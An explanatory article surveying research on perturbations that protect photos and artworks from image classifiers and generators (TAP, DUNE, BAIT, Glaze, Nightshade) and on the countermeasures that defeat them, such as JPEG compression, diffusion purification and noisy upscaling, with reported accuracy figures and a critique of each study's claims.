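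ADVIN reduced clean accuracy under adversarial training from 85.14% to 56.52%, while TAP only reduced it to 78.83%. But ADVIN's budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, so a pixel value of 120 could become anything from 88 to 152, and people would probably notice that. The experiment still shows that adversarial training can also converge to a useless solution. The network classified over 90% of its training photos correctly even with the trainer's perturbation added, but only 0.57% of test photos perturbed in the same way.

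The trainer still has two simple ways around these designs. One is to choose a different network. A DenseNet-121 adversarially trained on clean CIFAR-10 photos reached 83.27% accuracy. It still reached 77.85% when the training photos had stable noise and 72.42% when they had min-max-min noise. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 did about as well when trained on photos with stable noise (57.11%) as on clean ones (57.14%).

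The trainer can also increase the radius. Robust error-minimising noise, stable noise and min-max-min noise all assume that the trainer's radius is smaller than the owner's budget, because otherwise the trainer can cancel the noise completely. But the trainer is free to choose a larger radius. With a radius of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% accuracy when training on photos with robust error-minimising noise, practically the same as with clean photos. Stable and min-max-min noise probably have the same weakness, since they make the same assumption.

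### Compression and colour removal

Countermeasures that need much less computation also work if they match the type of perturbation. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) examined twelve perturbation methods and found that a perturbation's appearance depends on the network used to generate it. Networks early in training produce broad patches that differ strongly in colour, while fully trained networks produce fine-grained patterns, probably because networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. To check this, they generated perturbations against a single network at epochs 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60, and the patterns became finer at each stage.

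Error-minimising noise belongs to the first type, because the owner trains the network only briefly between noise updates. TAP belongs to the second. Converting photos to grayscale removes colour differences but keeps fine detail, which strong JPEG compression discards. The table gives clean accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Protection | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG |
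|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 |
| Error-minimising noise | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 |
| TAP | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 |
| SEP | 3.85 | 3.57 | 84.37 |
| Hand-made patches | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.28 | 34.04 | 85.15 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 36.55 | 42.44 | 82.53 |

Converting photos to grayscale has almost no effect on TAP but completely removes error-minimising noise. JPEG compression works against every protection in the table, though it lowers the model's accuracy by nine points even on clean photos. With TAP, accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than on clean compressed photos, so hardly any protection is left. Liu and colleagues trained on compressed photos in a seventh of the time that adversarial training took.

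A trainer who doesn't know the type of perturbation could try grayscale and JPEG separately and compare the results on a few clean photos. Applying them together also works, with accuracies between 69.86% and 83.09% for all twelve protection methods.

The recovery is weaker on larger photos. On 100 classes of ImageNet, JPEG compression raised accuracy on TAP photos from 24.64% to 44.74%, compared with 58.20% on clean photos compressed the same way. Milder compression also recovered less accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests, so a website that recompresses photos lightly would probably remove less of their protection.

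Owners can include compression when they craft the noise, but this worked poorly in these tests. Error-minimising noise crafted with a grayscale step survived grayscale, keeping accuracy to 16.60%, but JPEG still restored accuracy to 76.71%. Crafting with a JPEG step made no useful difference. Crafting with both steps kept accuracy after JPEG to 69.48%, but weakened the basic protection, so a trainer who used no countermeasure got 48.93%. Liu and colleagues also made hand-made patches larger and colourless, but a network trained on the patched images reached 93.01% without any countermeasure. A pattern that survives compression has to avoid the fine detail and colour differences that made it easy to learn. Liu and colleagues nevertheless expect better designs to get past their countermeasure.

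Some shortcuts are so regular that the trainer can subtract them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to the protected photos, and its weights came to resemble the owner's patterns. They then removed the component of each photo that lay along those weights and trained a network on the rest. This raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% for error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, and from 15.35% to 87.94% for the one-pixel shortcut. For TAP, accuracy rose only from 7.96% to 14.74%. TAP's perturbations are linearly separable on their own, but the trainer only has them mixed with the photos, where a linear model can't isolate them as well.

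### Augmentation that looks for the shortcut

Ordinary data augmentation barely helps against TAP. In the compression study, cutting out parts of photos gave 10.04% accuracy, and blending pairs of photos gave 19.14%. The false features evidently survive more kinds of augmentation than the shifts and flips used in crafting TAP.

UEraser, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries several random combinations of strong distortions and colour changes on each photo, then trains on the version with the highest loss. A perturbation makes a photo unusually easy to fit, so a change that raises the loss a lot has probably damaged the shortcut. The search matters most early in training, before the network has come to depend on the perturbation. Training a ResNet-18 this way takes 200 epochs instead of 30.

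In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) replaced the random trials with a gradient search over up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and inverting bright colours. They first trained a network on protected photos until it relied on the shortcut, then froze it. Next, they adjusted the mixture of operations to raise this network's loss as far as possible, with two penalties to keep the picture recognisable.

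On TAP photos, the searched mixture brought a ResNet-18 to 80.0% accuracy. One pair of results may be a copying error, because TAP and error-minimising noise have identical figures for both the gradient search (80.0%) and random sampling from the same operations (77.29%). The true figure for TAP is probably close to 80%, since a ResNet-50 reached 83.17% on TAP photos.

UEraser did better in the same tests, with 88.39% on TAP photos, even though it chooses from only three kinds of change. The gradient search had adapted its mixture to error-minimising noise, and that mixture worked poorly against some other protections. On autoregressive noise, the mixture gave 22.10%, compared with 89.36% for UEraser. UEraser is less dependable than these results suggest, since Pucheng Dang and colleagues, who did not develop the gradient search, measured only 51.13% with it on TAP photos.

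### Purification with a diffusion model

A trainer can also try to reconstruct the clean photos. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise step by step. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, use one as a cleaning tool. They first add noise to the protected photo $\tilde x$,

$$\bar x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise in this formula and α sets how much of the photo remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise. If α is well chosen, the random noise drowns out the perturbation but leaves the dog recognisable, and the model fills in the fine detail with what ordinary photos look like.

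A ResNet-18 trained on purified TAP photos reached 90.71% accuracy, up from 7.86% without purification. Training on purified photos that had never been perturbed gave 90.16%, so no protection was left. Robust error-minimising noise had resisted adversarial training best in these tests, but it also failed against purification, with accuracy reaching 88.49%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, purification restored accuracy to 76.52% for TAP photos but only to 39.79% for photos with robust noise.

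The trainer needs a suitable diffusion model, but it doesn't have to be trained on the same collection of photos. An existing model trained on small ImageNet pictures purified CIFAR-10 photos about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10. Even a diffusion model trained on TAP photos helped somewhat. The trainer also has to purify the photos only once and can then train any number of networks on them, whereas adversarial training adds computation to every run.

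Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude from a theorem that imperceptible protection is impossible. The theorem limits the average squared difference between the purified photo and the clean one to $2(\mu+1)\Delta$, provided the amount of noise lies in this range:

$$2\log\frac{2\|\delta\|^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\ \le\ \text{noise}\ \le\ \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, Δ is the average squared distance between the clean photo and images from the same source, and μ is a positive constant. A larger perturbation δ raises the lower limit, so an owner who wants to resist purification has to change the photo more.

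The theorem doesn't support the broader conclusion, though. The range is empty unless $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$, and the limit on the squared difference is then at least $5.6d$, or 5.6 per pixel value. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, no squared difference can exceed 4 per pixel value, so the limit would hold even for a purifier that returned a random picture. The case for purification therefore depends on the experiments, which are strong for CIFAR-10.

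### Changing how the network learns

On TAP photos, a network learns something useful in its first epochs before it comes to rely on the wrong rule. Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 67.13% accuracy by stopping training at the best moment, but finding that moment requires clean photos, and training ends long before the network has learned all it could.

Staged training tries to extend this early phase. Dang and colleagues monitor how the network represents photos just before classifying them. Photos of the same class form loose, overlapping groups for some time when the network learns from the pictures, but quickly form tight, separate groups when it learns the perturbation. Whenever the groups become too distinct, the program returns to the previous epoch and lowers the learning rate, starting with the earliest layers, where Dang and colleagues had found most of the damage. The trainer doesn't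 need clean photos because the program can measure the groups on protected ones.

With staged training, a ResNet-18 reached 82.48% accuracy on TAP photos, up from 6.82%. Adding colour changes and a final round of training on all layers raised this to 85.08%. This full version took 3.1 hours on average, longer than ordinary training but shorter than adversarial training. Its accuracy varied widely by network, from 84.72% with a large residual network to 51.38% with a VGG-16 and 46.63% with a DenseNet-121. A trainer can pick a network that works, but needs some clean photos to find out which one does.

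A trainer can also have the network learn features without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered copies of one photo and to separate them from other photos. A simple classifier then sorts these features into classes. TAP connects false features with labels, so it has less influence on a network that ignores the labels. In their 2023 work on transferable poisoning, Liu and colleagues tested four such methods on TAP photos. Accuracy was between 75.17% and 76.66%, compared with 6.94% for ordinary training. Clean photos gave about 91%, so part of the protection remained.

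The owner can respond by crafting one perturbation against both kinds of learning, alternating between them. Liu and colleagues did this with error-minimising noise, and the best of the six training methods they tried reached 41.72%. This measures protection more realistically than the result for one fixed method, because a trainer can use whichever method works best.

Retraining the last layer on clean photos showed that a ResNet-18 trained on TAP photos had learned useful features, but it is a poor countermeasure because training from scratch on the same clean photos works better. Other networks trained on TAP photos also learned useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 64.73% accuracy with a VGG-16, 71.70% with a GoogLeNet and 68.97% with a vision transformer, each more than 20 points above the same network with random features. With error-minimising noise, the VGG-16 did only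 two points better than with random features, and the GoogLeNet did worse than with random features.

### DUNE, a design against several countermeasures

Compression showed that removing fine detail works against some perturbations and removing colour works against others. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of perturbation in a method called DUNE. The first part closely resembles class-targeted TAP. It assigns each photo the class three places after its true one, keeps the perturbation within 8/255, and uses the average gradient of five trained networks. The second part adds the same amounts of red, green and blue to every photo in a class. A search program chooses the three amounts so that networks classify the photos as the assigned wrong class.

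The even colour shift survives JPEG compression, which largely preserves the average colour of an area, and the fine pattern survives conversion to grayscale. When Wang and colleagues used only the fine pattern from a single network, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.66%. When they used only the colour shift, conversion to grayscale restored it to 70.93%.

DUNE and twelve older methods were tested against seven countermeasures on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18, again as clean accuracy in per cent. The last countermeasure was designed to counter class-wise blur and applies random transformations to the image.

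| Countermeasure | TAP | SEP | Class-wise blur | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.41 | 9.42 | 25.48 | 13.26 |
| Adversarial training | 82.81 | 62.51 | 49.32 | 24.96 |
| UEraser | 66.46 | 22.79 | 40.78 | 19.55 |
| Subtracting linear patterns | 46.35 | 12.58 | 28.66 | 12.81 |
| Grayscale | 20.99 | 9.66 | 22.89 | 10.18 |
| JPEG | 81.32 | 81.12 | 43.31 | 28.88 |
| Diffusion purification | 86.33 | 82.59 | 34.18 | 57.49 |
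| Random transformations | 78.24 | 48.10 | 72.02 | 19.21 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the results as "a lower average test accuracy of 14.95% to 50.82%". These figures are DUNE's reductions in percentage points compared with the other methods. With DUNE, accuracy averages 23.29% for a ResNet-18 and 22.77% for a VGG-19. The smallest reduction is relative to the best competitor, which averaged 37.72% on the VGG-19, and the largest is relative to the worst, which averaged 74.11% on the ResNet-18.

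Averaging over countermeasures also overstates the protection, since the trainer will keep the one that works best. With the best countermeasure in the average for each method, accuracy reaches 57.49% against DUNE, 72.02% against class-wise blur, and more than 80% against TAP and SEP. Wang and colleagues themselves found a still better countermeasure to DUNE. They normalised the colour channels of each photo separately, then applied JPEG compression, and a ResNet-18 reached 67.97%. Normalisation removes a constant colour shift and JPEG removes much of the fine pattern, which would explain the result. The accuracy is still 11 to 14 points lower than the same treatment achieved against six older methods, so DUNE does improve on them.

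Part of the improvement comes from a looser limit on visibility, because the colour shift doesn't count towards the 8/255 budget. Wang and colleagues limit the shift with measures of how similar two pictures look, and they describe the extra noise as part of the design. TAP and SEP had to stay within 8/255 in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much better DUNE would be at the same visibility. On 100 classes of ImageNet, UEraser raised accuracy from 6.78% to 49.22%, which suggests that even the looser limit doesn't give reliable protection on larger photos.

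### The owner moves first

As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued about face recognition, the owner has to commit to a perturbation before the trainer chooses a response. An owner can switch to DUNE for new photos, but a trainer who collected copies in 2021 can try any method invented while those copies are still useful, and needs only one that works.

The history of these countermeasures fits the argument. Someone who released photos with TAP in 2021 might have expected the computation required for adversarial training to deter trainers. By 2023, JPEG compression worked about as well as adversarial training with a fraction of the computation, and diffusion purification worked better. Robust error-minimising noise was introduced in 2022 to withstand adversarial training, but within about a year trainers could overcome it on CIFAR-10 photos with a larger adversarial training radius, a grayscale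 filter or a diffusion model. DUNE is too recent to judge much from its record, especially as the strongest countermeasure to it so far comes from its own designers.

Protection can still be worthwhile if a trainer could eventually undo it, because the trainer may not bother. Recovery is rarely complete. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method could yet restore the accuracy of clean training. On CIFAR-10, the best methods have narrowed the gap for TAP to between two and four points, but on ImageNet photos, compression that takes little computation left a gap of 17. The trainer also has to notice the problem, find out which countermeasure works, and pay for the computation. If similar clean photos are easy to get, it's simpler to discard the protected ones, which gives the owner what they wanted without an unbreakable perturbation. Delaying the trainer can also be enough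 if the photos lose their value within a few years.

These obstacles deter some trainers much more than others. A company that collects millions of photos of dogs and ships can replace any it discards, but a company that wants to recognise a particular person needs that person's portraits, and a face remains useful for identification for many years. The obstacles also shrink when one trainer shares a purified collection, or the program that produced it, with others. Perturbations are therefore most likely to deter trainers from using ordinary, replaceable pictures, and least likely to protect private portraits, which are often given as the reason for making them.

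## Testing it on pre-trained models, image generators and other tasks

The networks in the tests so far started from random parameters, but most people building an image classifier now start from a network already trained on a large public collection such as ImageNet. They replace its last layer with a new one that has one output per class, then continue training on their own photos, which is called fine-tuning. The downloaded network already responds to edges, textures and parts of objects, so fine-tuning needs fewer labelled photos and less computing time.

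Most perturbations work because a network trained from random parameters learns them before it learns the images' content. A pre-trained network has already learned much of that content, so it may fit the images without relying on the perturbation.

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all layers of ImageNet-pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10 photos protected with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in per cent. Transferable noise and game-based noise are newer variants of error-minimising noise, and BAIT is the method Li and colleagues propose.

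| Protection | ResNet-18 from scratch | ResNet-18 pre-trained | ResNet-50 from scratch | ResNet-50 pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | – | 86.48 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 13.45 | 57.54 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 | 25.57 | 85.06 |
| Transferable noise | 10.67 | 82.72 | 12.23 | 85.68 |
| Hand-made patches | 13.54 | 54.20 | 15.94 | 65.00 |
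| Game-based noise | 13.25 | 23.17 | 12.97 | 71.42 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 10.01 | 14.82 |

Of the older methods, transferable noise gave the best protection against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but it gave almost none against a pre-trained one. Game-based noise still worked on the pre-trained ResNet-18 but failed on the ResNet-50, so an image owner can't rely on a good result from a single network. The perturbations were even less effective against pre-trained vision transformers, one of which reached over 90% accuracy on photos with transferable noise.

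When Li and colleagues tracked the fine-tuning on photos with error-minimising noise, training accuracy and clean accuracy rose together. The optimisation converged to a useful solution even though the owner had protected every photo. The parameters also changed about as much as they did on clean photos. To check that pre-training was responsible, they replaced the pre-trained layers step by step with randomly initialised ones, and clean accuracy fell each time.

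The low learning rate in these experiments may have helped the trainer. It was 0.001, a hundredth of the usual starting rate for training from scratch. A low rate keeps a network close to its pre-trained weights, and a trainer who used a higher one might lose some of the benefit of pre-training.

### A head start in the two-class example

Li and colleagues did not test TAP, but the earlier example with dogs and ships shows how pre-training could defeat it. Suppose the trainer first trains the model on clean images until its weights are $10\,c$, where the loss is 0.00004, and then fine-tunes it on protected ones. The weights become $10\,c+a\,u$, with $a$ growing from zero, and the scores are

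$$\text{protected dog: } -5.06+1.006\,a \qquad\qquad \text{clean dog: } 10.06-0.506\,a$$

At the start, the model classifies every protected dog as a ship. At $a=10$ both scores are 5.0, so it classifies both protected and clean images correctly, with a loss of 0.007 on each. It would misclassify clean dogs only after $a$ passed 19.9, which takes nearly 20,000 times as many updates as reaching 10 because the gradient has almost vanished by then.

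The same model got every clean image wrong when it started from zero, so the difference comes only from the starting point. A deep network can change in many more ways than this model, so the example shows only that pre-training could counteract TAP.

### Binding perturbations to wrong labels

Li and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using a pre-trained model to craft the noise in three older methods, but it helped only a little. A pre-trained ResNet-18 still reached 59.84% accuracy with error-minimising noise on the photos, 56.08% with the robust version and 82.65% with transferable noise.

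BAIT, short for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets", uses one perturbation per class and makes each one strong enough to override the picture. The "dog" perturbation, for instance, should make a pre-trained network classify a photo of a ship as a dog. If $x^i$ is a photo from class $i$, and $\delta^j$ and $y^j$ are the perturbation and label of a different class $j$, the owner solves

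$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^i+\delta^j;\theta),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^i+\delta^i;\theta),\,y^i\big)$$

The right-hand part describes a trainer who fine-tunes on the released photos, each with its own class's perturbation and correct label. In the left-hand part, the owner adds another class's perturbation to a photo and optimizes the perturbations so that the network predicts that class. The owner uses these mismatches only while crafting the perturbations. A released photo of a dog has the dog perturbation and the label "dog", so BAIT creates a shortcut, unlike class-targeted TAP.

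The owner approximates the trainer's run with a single update and chooses the wrong classes in three stages, from easy to hard:

1. For the first 30 epochs, use the wrong class that the network considers most likely for the photo.
2. For the next 30, choose a wrong class at random.
3. For the last 30, use the class that the network considers least likely.

With only the first stage, a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photos. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and using all three lowered it to 14.40%. Some of the drop might come from longer crafting, if the versions with fewer stages also ran for fewer epochs.

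BAIT is the strongest method in these tests, but it has weaknesses. When Li and colleagues crafted perturbations on CIFAR-10 and applied them to 100 classes of ImageNet, a pre-trained network still reached 24.22% accuracy, far above the 1% expected from guessing. Very strong JPEG compression restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean photos compressed the same way. Li and colleagues discount this result because such compression visibly damages the photos, but a trainer may not mind ugly training data. BAIT also adds the same perturbation to every photo in a class, so a trainer could try to recover it by averaging those photos.

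### Freezing the early layers

Many trainers freeze part of a pre-trained network and train only the rest. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of frozen layers affects protection. The experiments used a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks, and measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Protection | From scratch, nothing frozen | Pre-trained, last two blocks frozen | Pre-trained, first block frozen | Pre-trained, first two blocks frozen |
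|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 95.21 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 55.48 | 64.93 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25 | 24.83 | 29.38 | 45.76 |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.83 | 14.57 | 29.34 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 12.41 | 33.61 | 79.27 |

Freezing the first two blocks weakened every protection in the table and made autoregressive noise almost ineffective. Freezing the last two blocks did not weaken that noise, presumably because the early layers could still learn it. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they froze the first block. Game-based noise, the older method that had held up best on a pre-trained ResNet-18, lost much of its effect.

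To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared each layer's outputs for a clean photo and its protected version. In a network trained from scratch on protected photos, the difference grew from layer to layer. In a pre-trained network with frozen early layers, the first two blocks produced almost the same outputs for both versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. The later, trainable layers therefore received very little of the perturbation.

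Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between perturbations, which contain relatively more fine detail, and ordinary photos, in which most of the variation is gradual. The early layers of a pre-trained network have learned to respond to patterns common in photos and respond little to others, an effect the researchers call semantic filtering.

The explanation fits shortcuts better than it fits TAP. A TAP perturbation has to survive the early layers of the crafting model, so it might survive those of the trainer's network too. But Wang and colleagues did not test TAP either, and whether it works against fine-tuning is still unknown.

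Wang and colleagues' experiments with perturbations crafted on a pre-trained network suggest that the trainer's exact starting parameters matter. The best of these perturbations limited clean accuracy to between 10% and 28% when the trainer started from the same parameters. When the trainer used parameters from a different pre-training run, accuracy rose to 45% or more. Many trainers download the same few public models, and an image owner could guess one of them, so Wang and colleagues seem to go too far in dismissing the first case as unrealistic. However, the trainer can always switch to another model.

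Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), tries to find perturbations that pass through the early layers of any pre-trained network. It alternates between two steps, as error-minimising noise does, but changes the loss used to train the crafting network:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}(g_\theta(x+\delta))-\mathrm{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|^2$$

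Here $g_\theta$ is the output of the crafting network's early layers, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the output of the same layers in a frozen pre-trained network. Each layer has many channels, each detecting one pattern, and a Gram matrix records which channels respond together. The second term keeps the crafting network's early layers responding to protected photos much as the pre-trained network responds to clean ones. The owner then adjusts the perturbation to lower the crafting network's classification loss, so the perturbation has to lower that loss through layers that resemble pre-trained ones.

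A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images protected with SSC reached only 12.34% accuracy. When the network was pre-trained on ImageNet and its early layers were frozen, it reached 32.96%, more than three times the accuracy of guessing. SSC still outperformed seven older methods, with which the pre-trained network reached between 46.88% and 66.77%.

A trainer can also strengthen the filter. Wang and colleagues pre-trained a network with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, so that those layers would extract mainly information about the class. With the strongest version, accuracy rose to 55.29% against SSC and to 80.57% against error-minimising noise. Wang and colleagues did not compare SSC with BAIT. BAIT's lower figures don't show which method protects better, because they come mostly from tests in which every layer could change.

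### Tasks that do not use class labels

Ye and colleagues tested whether protection carries over to tasks other than classification, using Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photos with several kinds of annotation. They trained one network on four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding distinctive points, estimating distances, and dividing the picture into regions. The perturbations included error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and the one-pixel shortcut, but not TAP.

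After 100 epochs, the network did about as well on all four tasks as one trained on clean photos, with differences hardly larger than random variation. Crafting error-minimising noise for two tasks together did not help much either, whether the tasks were similar, such as recognising objects and scenes, or very different.

There is no particular reason to expect a signal tied to class labels to harm other tasks. Suppose every photo of a kitchen contains the same faint pattern. A classifier can lower its loss by learning the pattern, because it predicts the label "kitchen". But the pattern contains no information about the distance to each point in the room, which differs from one kitchen to the next. A network that estimates distances can therefore lower its loss only by learning from what the photo shows.

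This argument doesn't explain why the network also learned to classify scenes from the protected photos. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks interfere with one another, since an update that helps one can hinder another, and their measure of learnability, SAL, developed differently for each task. Another possible reason is that the four tasks share most of the network. Learning to estimate distances forces the shared layers to represent the room, and the classifier can then use that representation, much as it would use pre-trained features. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations may have been too weak for this collection. Training the same network on the same protected photos for scene classification alone would help to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

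Protection can carry over to a second task that also depends on classes. Li and colleagues applied perturbations crafted on CIFAR-10 to Pascal VOC, where a network has to mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the true one. For aeroplanes, BAIT reduced the overlap from 80.9% to 40.0%, and hand-made patches reduced it to 41.3%. For bicycles, however, the overlap rose from 35.6% to about 50% with both methods. UnSeg, which was designed for this task, lowered it to 30.5% for aeroplanes and 16.4% for bicycles. An owner who knows the trainer's task can therefore protect images better, but owners usually can't find out what it is.

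### How an image generator learns

Artists who worry about AI are mostly concerned with generators, which produce new pictures from a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, is a latent diffusion model. Training it on a captioned picture involves four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation.
2. The program adds random noise to this list, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot.
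3. A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy list and the caption and predicts the noise.
4. The program adjusts the denoiser's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the noise it really added.

The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, $z_t$ is the noisy list, $t$ indicates how much noise it contains and $c$ is the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

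Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune an existing generator instead of training one from scratch. They repeat the four steps on a few of the artist's works, usually without changing the encoder. Fine-tuning is therefore the normal case for these tools, whereas most research on protecting photos from classifiers treats it as an exception.

### What Glaze, Nightshade and Anti-DreamBooth corrupt

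**Glaze** changes how the encoder represents an artwork. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, says the tool picks a different style, produces a version of the artwork in that style, and then computes a perturbation that moves the original's latent representation towards that of the restyled version. Glaze uses a separate measure of visual similarity to keep the change small. People still see a charcoal drawing, for example, but the denoiser may receive something closer to an oil painting and learn to associate that with the artist's name. Class-targeted TAP works in a similar way. Mist, another tool for artists, also targets the encoder.

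**Anti-DreamBooth** searches for perturbations that maximize the denoiser's prediction error. It was designed to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on someone's portraits to make fake pictures of that person, but it also works against style imitation.

**Nightshade**, from the team behind Glaze, targets companies that train on scraped pictures. It corrupts the link between words and images, so that a picture captioned "dog" still looks like a dog to people but has a latent representation closer to a cat's. A model trained on enough of these pictures should draw the wrong thing when asked for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that a small number of samples can be enough, and presents the tool as a way to deter companies from ignoring artists' requests not to scrape their work.

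Protection against an image generator has worked if the generated pictures look bad, don't resemble the artist's style or the person, or show the wrong subject. Clean accuracy can't measure this, because a prompt has no single correct picture. People have to judge the results, since automatic scores are unreliable for style.

The training loss probably still falls on protected images. With Glaze and Mist, the denoiser still has the ordinary task of predicting noise, but on latent representations that suggest another style. Nightshade does much the same with subjects. Anti-DreamBooth should raise the loss at the start, but fine-tuning can then lower it by learning the perturbation along with the face. This is an inference from the tools' objectives, with little direct evidence, because the main test of these tools reports picture quality but no loss curves. A low loss would show only that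 the denoiser predicts noise well on the pictures it was given, not whose style it has learned.

### Testing the tools with human judges

In that test, Hönig, Rando and colleagues imitated ten artists, five historical and five contemporary (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2024). They protected 18 works by each artist with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at the strongest settings and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with a standard public script. They then generated pictures for ten prompts per artist.

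Five people compared each picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected works. In one study they chose the better picture, and in another they chose the picture closer to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the model trained on protected works. A rate of 50% means the protection makes no noticeable difference, and a rate near 0% means it works very well.

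Hönig and colleagues tried four ways to get around the protection:

- adding a little random noise to the pictures
- purifying them with another image generator
- adding noise and then running a program that enlarges pictures ("noisy upscaling")
- a more complex method, IMPRESS++, which uses knowledge of the generator's internals

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median success rate above 40% for each of the three tools. The enlarging program was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the added noise and much of the perturbation with it. Glaze's developers had earlier tested compressing the pictures with JPEG before enlarging them, which works less well because the program magnifies the compression artifacts.

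Glaze also lost much of its effect even when no one tried to get around it. When Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned directly on Glazed works, the judges preferred the result in 30% of cases, while the original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10%. After consulting Glaze's developers, Hönig and colleagues found only small differences between their fine-tuning script and the developers' script, mainly in the software library, the model and the training settings. TAP's results on CIFAR-10 were similarly sensitive to the training routine.

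The judges were paid online workers, and most artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part. Professional artists might notice differences that these judges missed. But potential buyers are often not experts either, and what buyers think affects an artist's income. A rate of 40% means the protection still had some effect on average. Hönig and colleagues report that the best of the four results for each prompt beat the result from the model trained on unprotected works, but that comparison gave the imitator four attempts and the other model only one.

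Protection was much stronger for some artists than for others, often because the generator could not imitate them well even from unprotected works. An artist cannot check this in advance.

### Glaze's replies and its current version

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Glaze's developers objected that the evaluation of an earlier attack relied on automatic scores and that the attack worked poorly for contemporary artists, whose work was scarce in the generator's original training data. Hönig and colleagues designed their test to meet both objections. They used human judges, and noisy upscaling succeeded about equally often for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

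They informed Glaze's developers before publishing. Glaze 2.0, which came out after they had finished the study with judges, did not stop their methods. The developers then released version 2.1 to resist those methods. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the developers also argued that noisy upscaling and purification reduce the quality of the pictures. *GLEAN* presents a removal method trained on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reports promising results.

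In November 2026, the Glaze website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered Glaze 2.2 as the current download. It listed support for newer Nvidia graphics cards as the change in that version, and identified 2.1 as the version that resists a new attack. The site still linked to Nightshade.

### Learning to recognise the perturbation

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, including people who want to defeat them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran the tools on their own pictures to get pairs of clean and protected versions, then trained a network to reconstruct the perturbation from the protected version alone.

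For a new picture, LightShed estimates the perturbation, uses the estimate to decide whether the picture is protected, and then subtracts it. It identified 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. A single trained network can also recognise several kinds of protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the regular structure of the perturbations, which vary less than the pictures do.

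Before LightShed appeared, Nightshade's developers argued that detection would still give artists what they wanted, because a company that can recognise protected pictures will probably leave them out of its training data. They also pointed out that a detector would have to process millions or billions of pictures. The first argument is a good one against a tool that only detects, but it is much weaker against LightShed, because a company that can restore the pictures has less reason to discard them. Foerster and colleagues report that the removal is effective, but the 99.98% figure is for detection and doesn't measure how well a generator learns from the restored pictures.

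Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project page. LightShed's developers share their code only on request and for research, which may slow misuse. However, removing a perturbation may not require a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-to-image models, such as FLUX, can do better than some removal methods trained with clean originals.

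### Editing a protected picture

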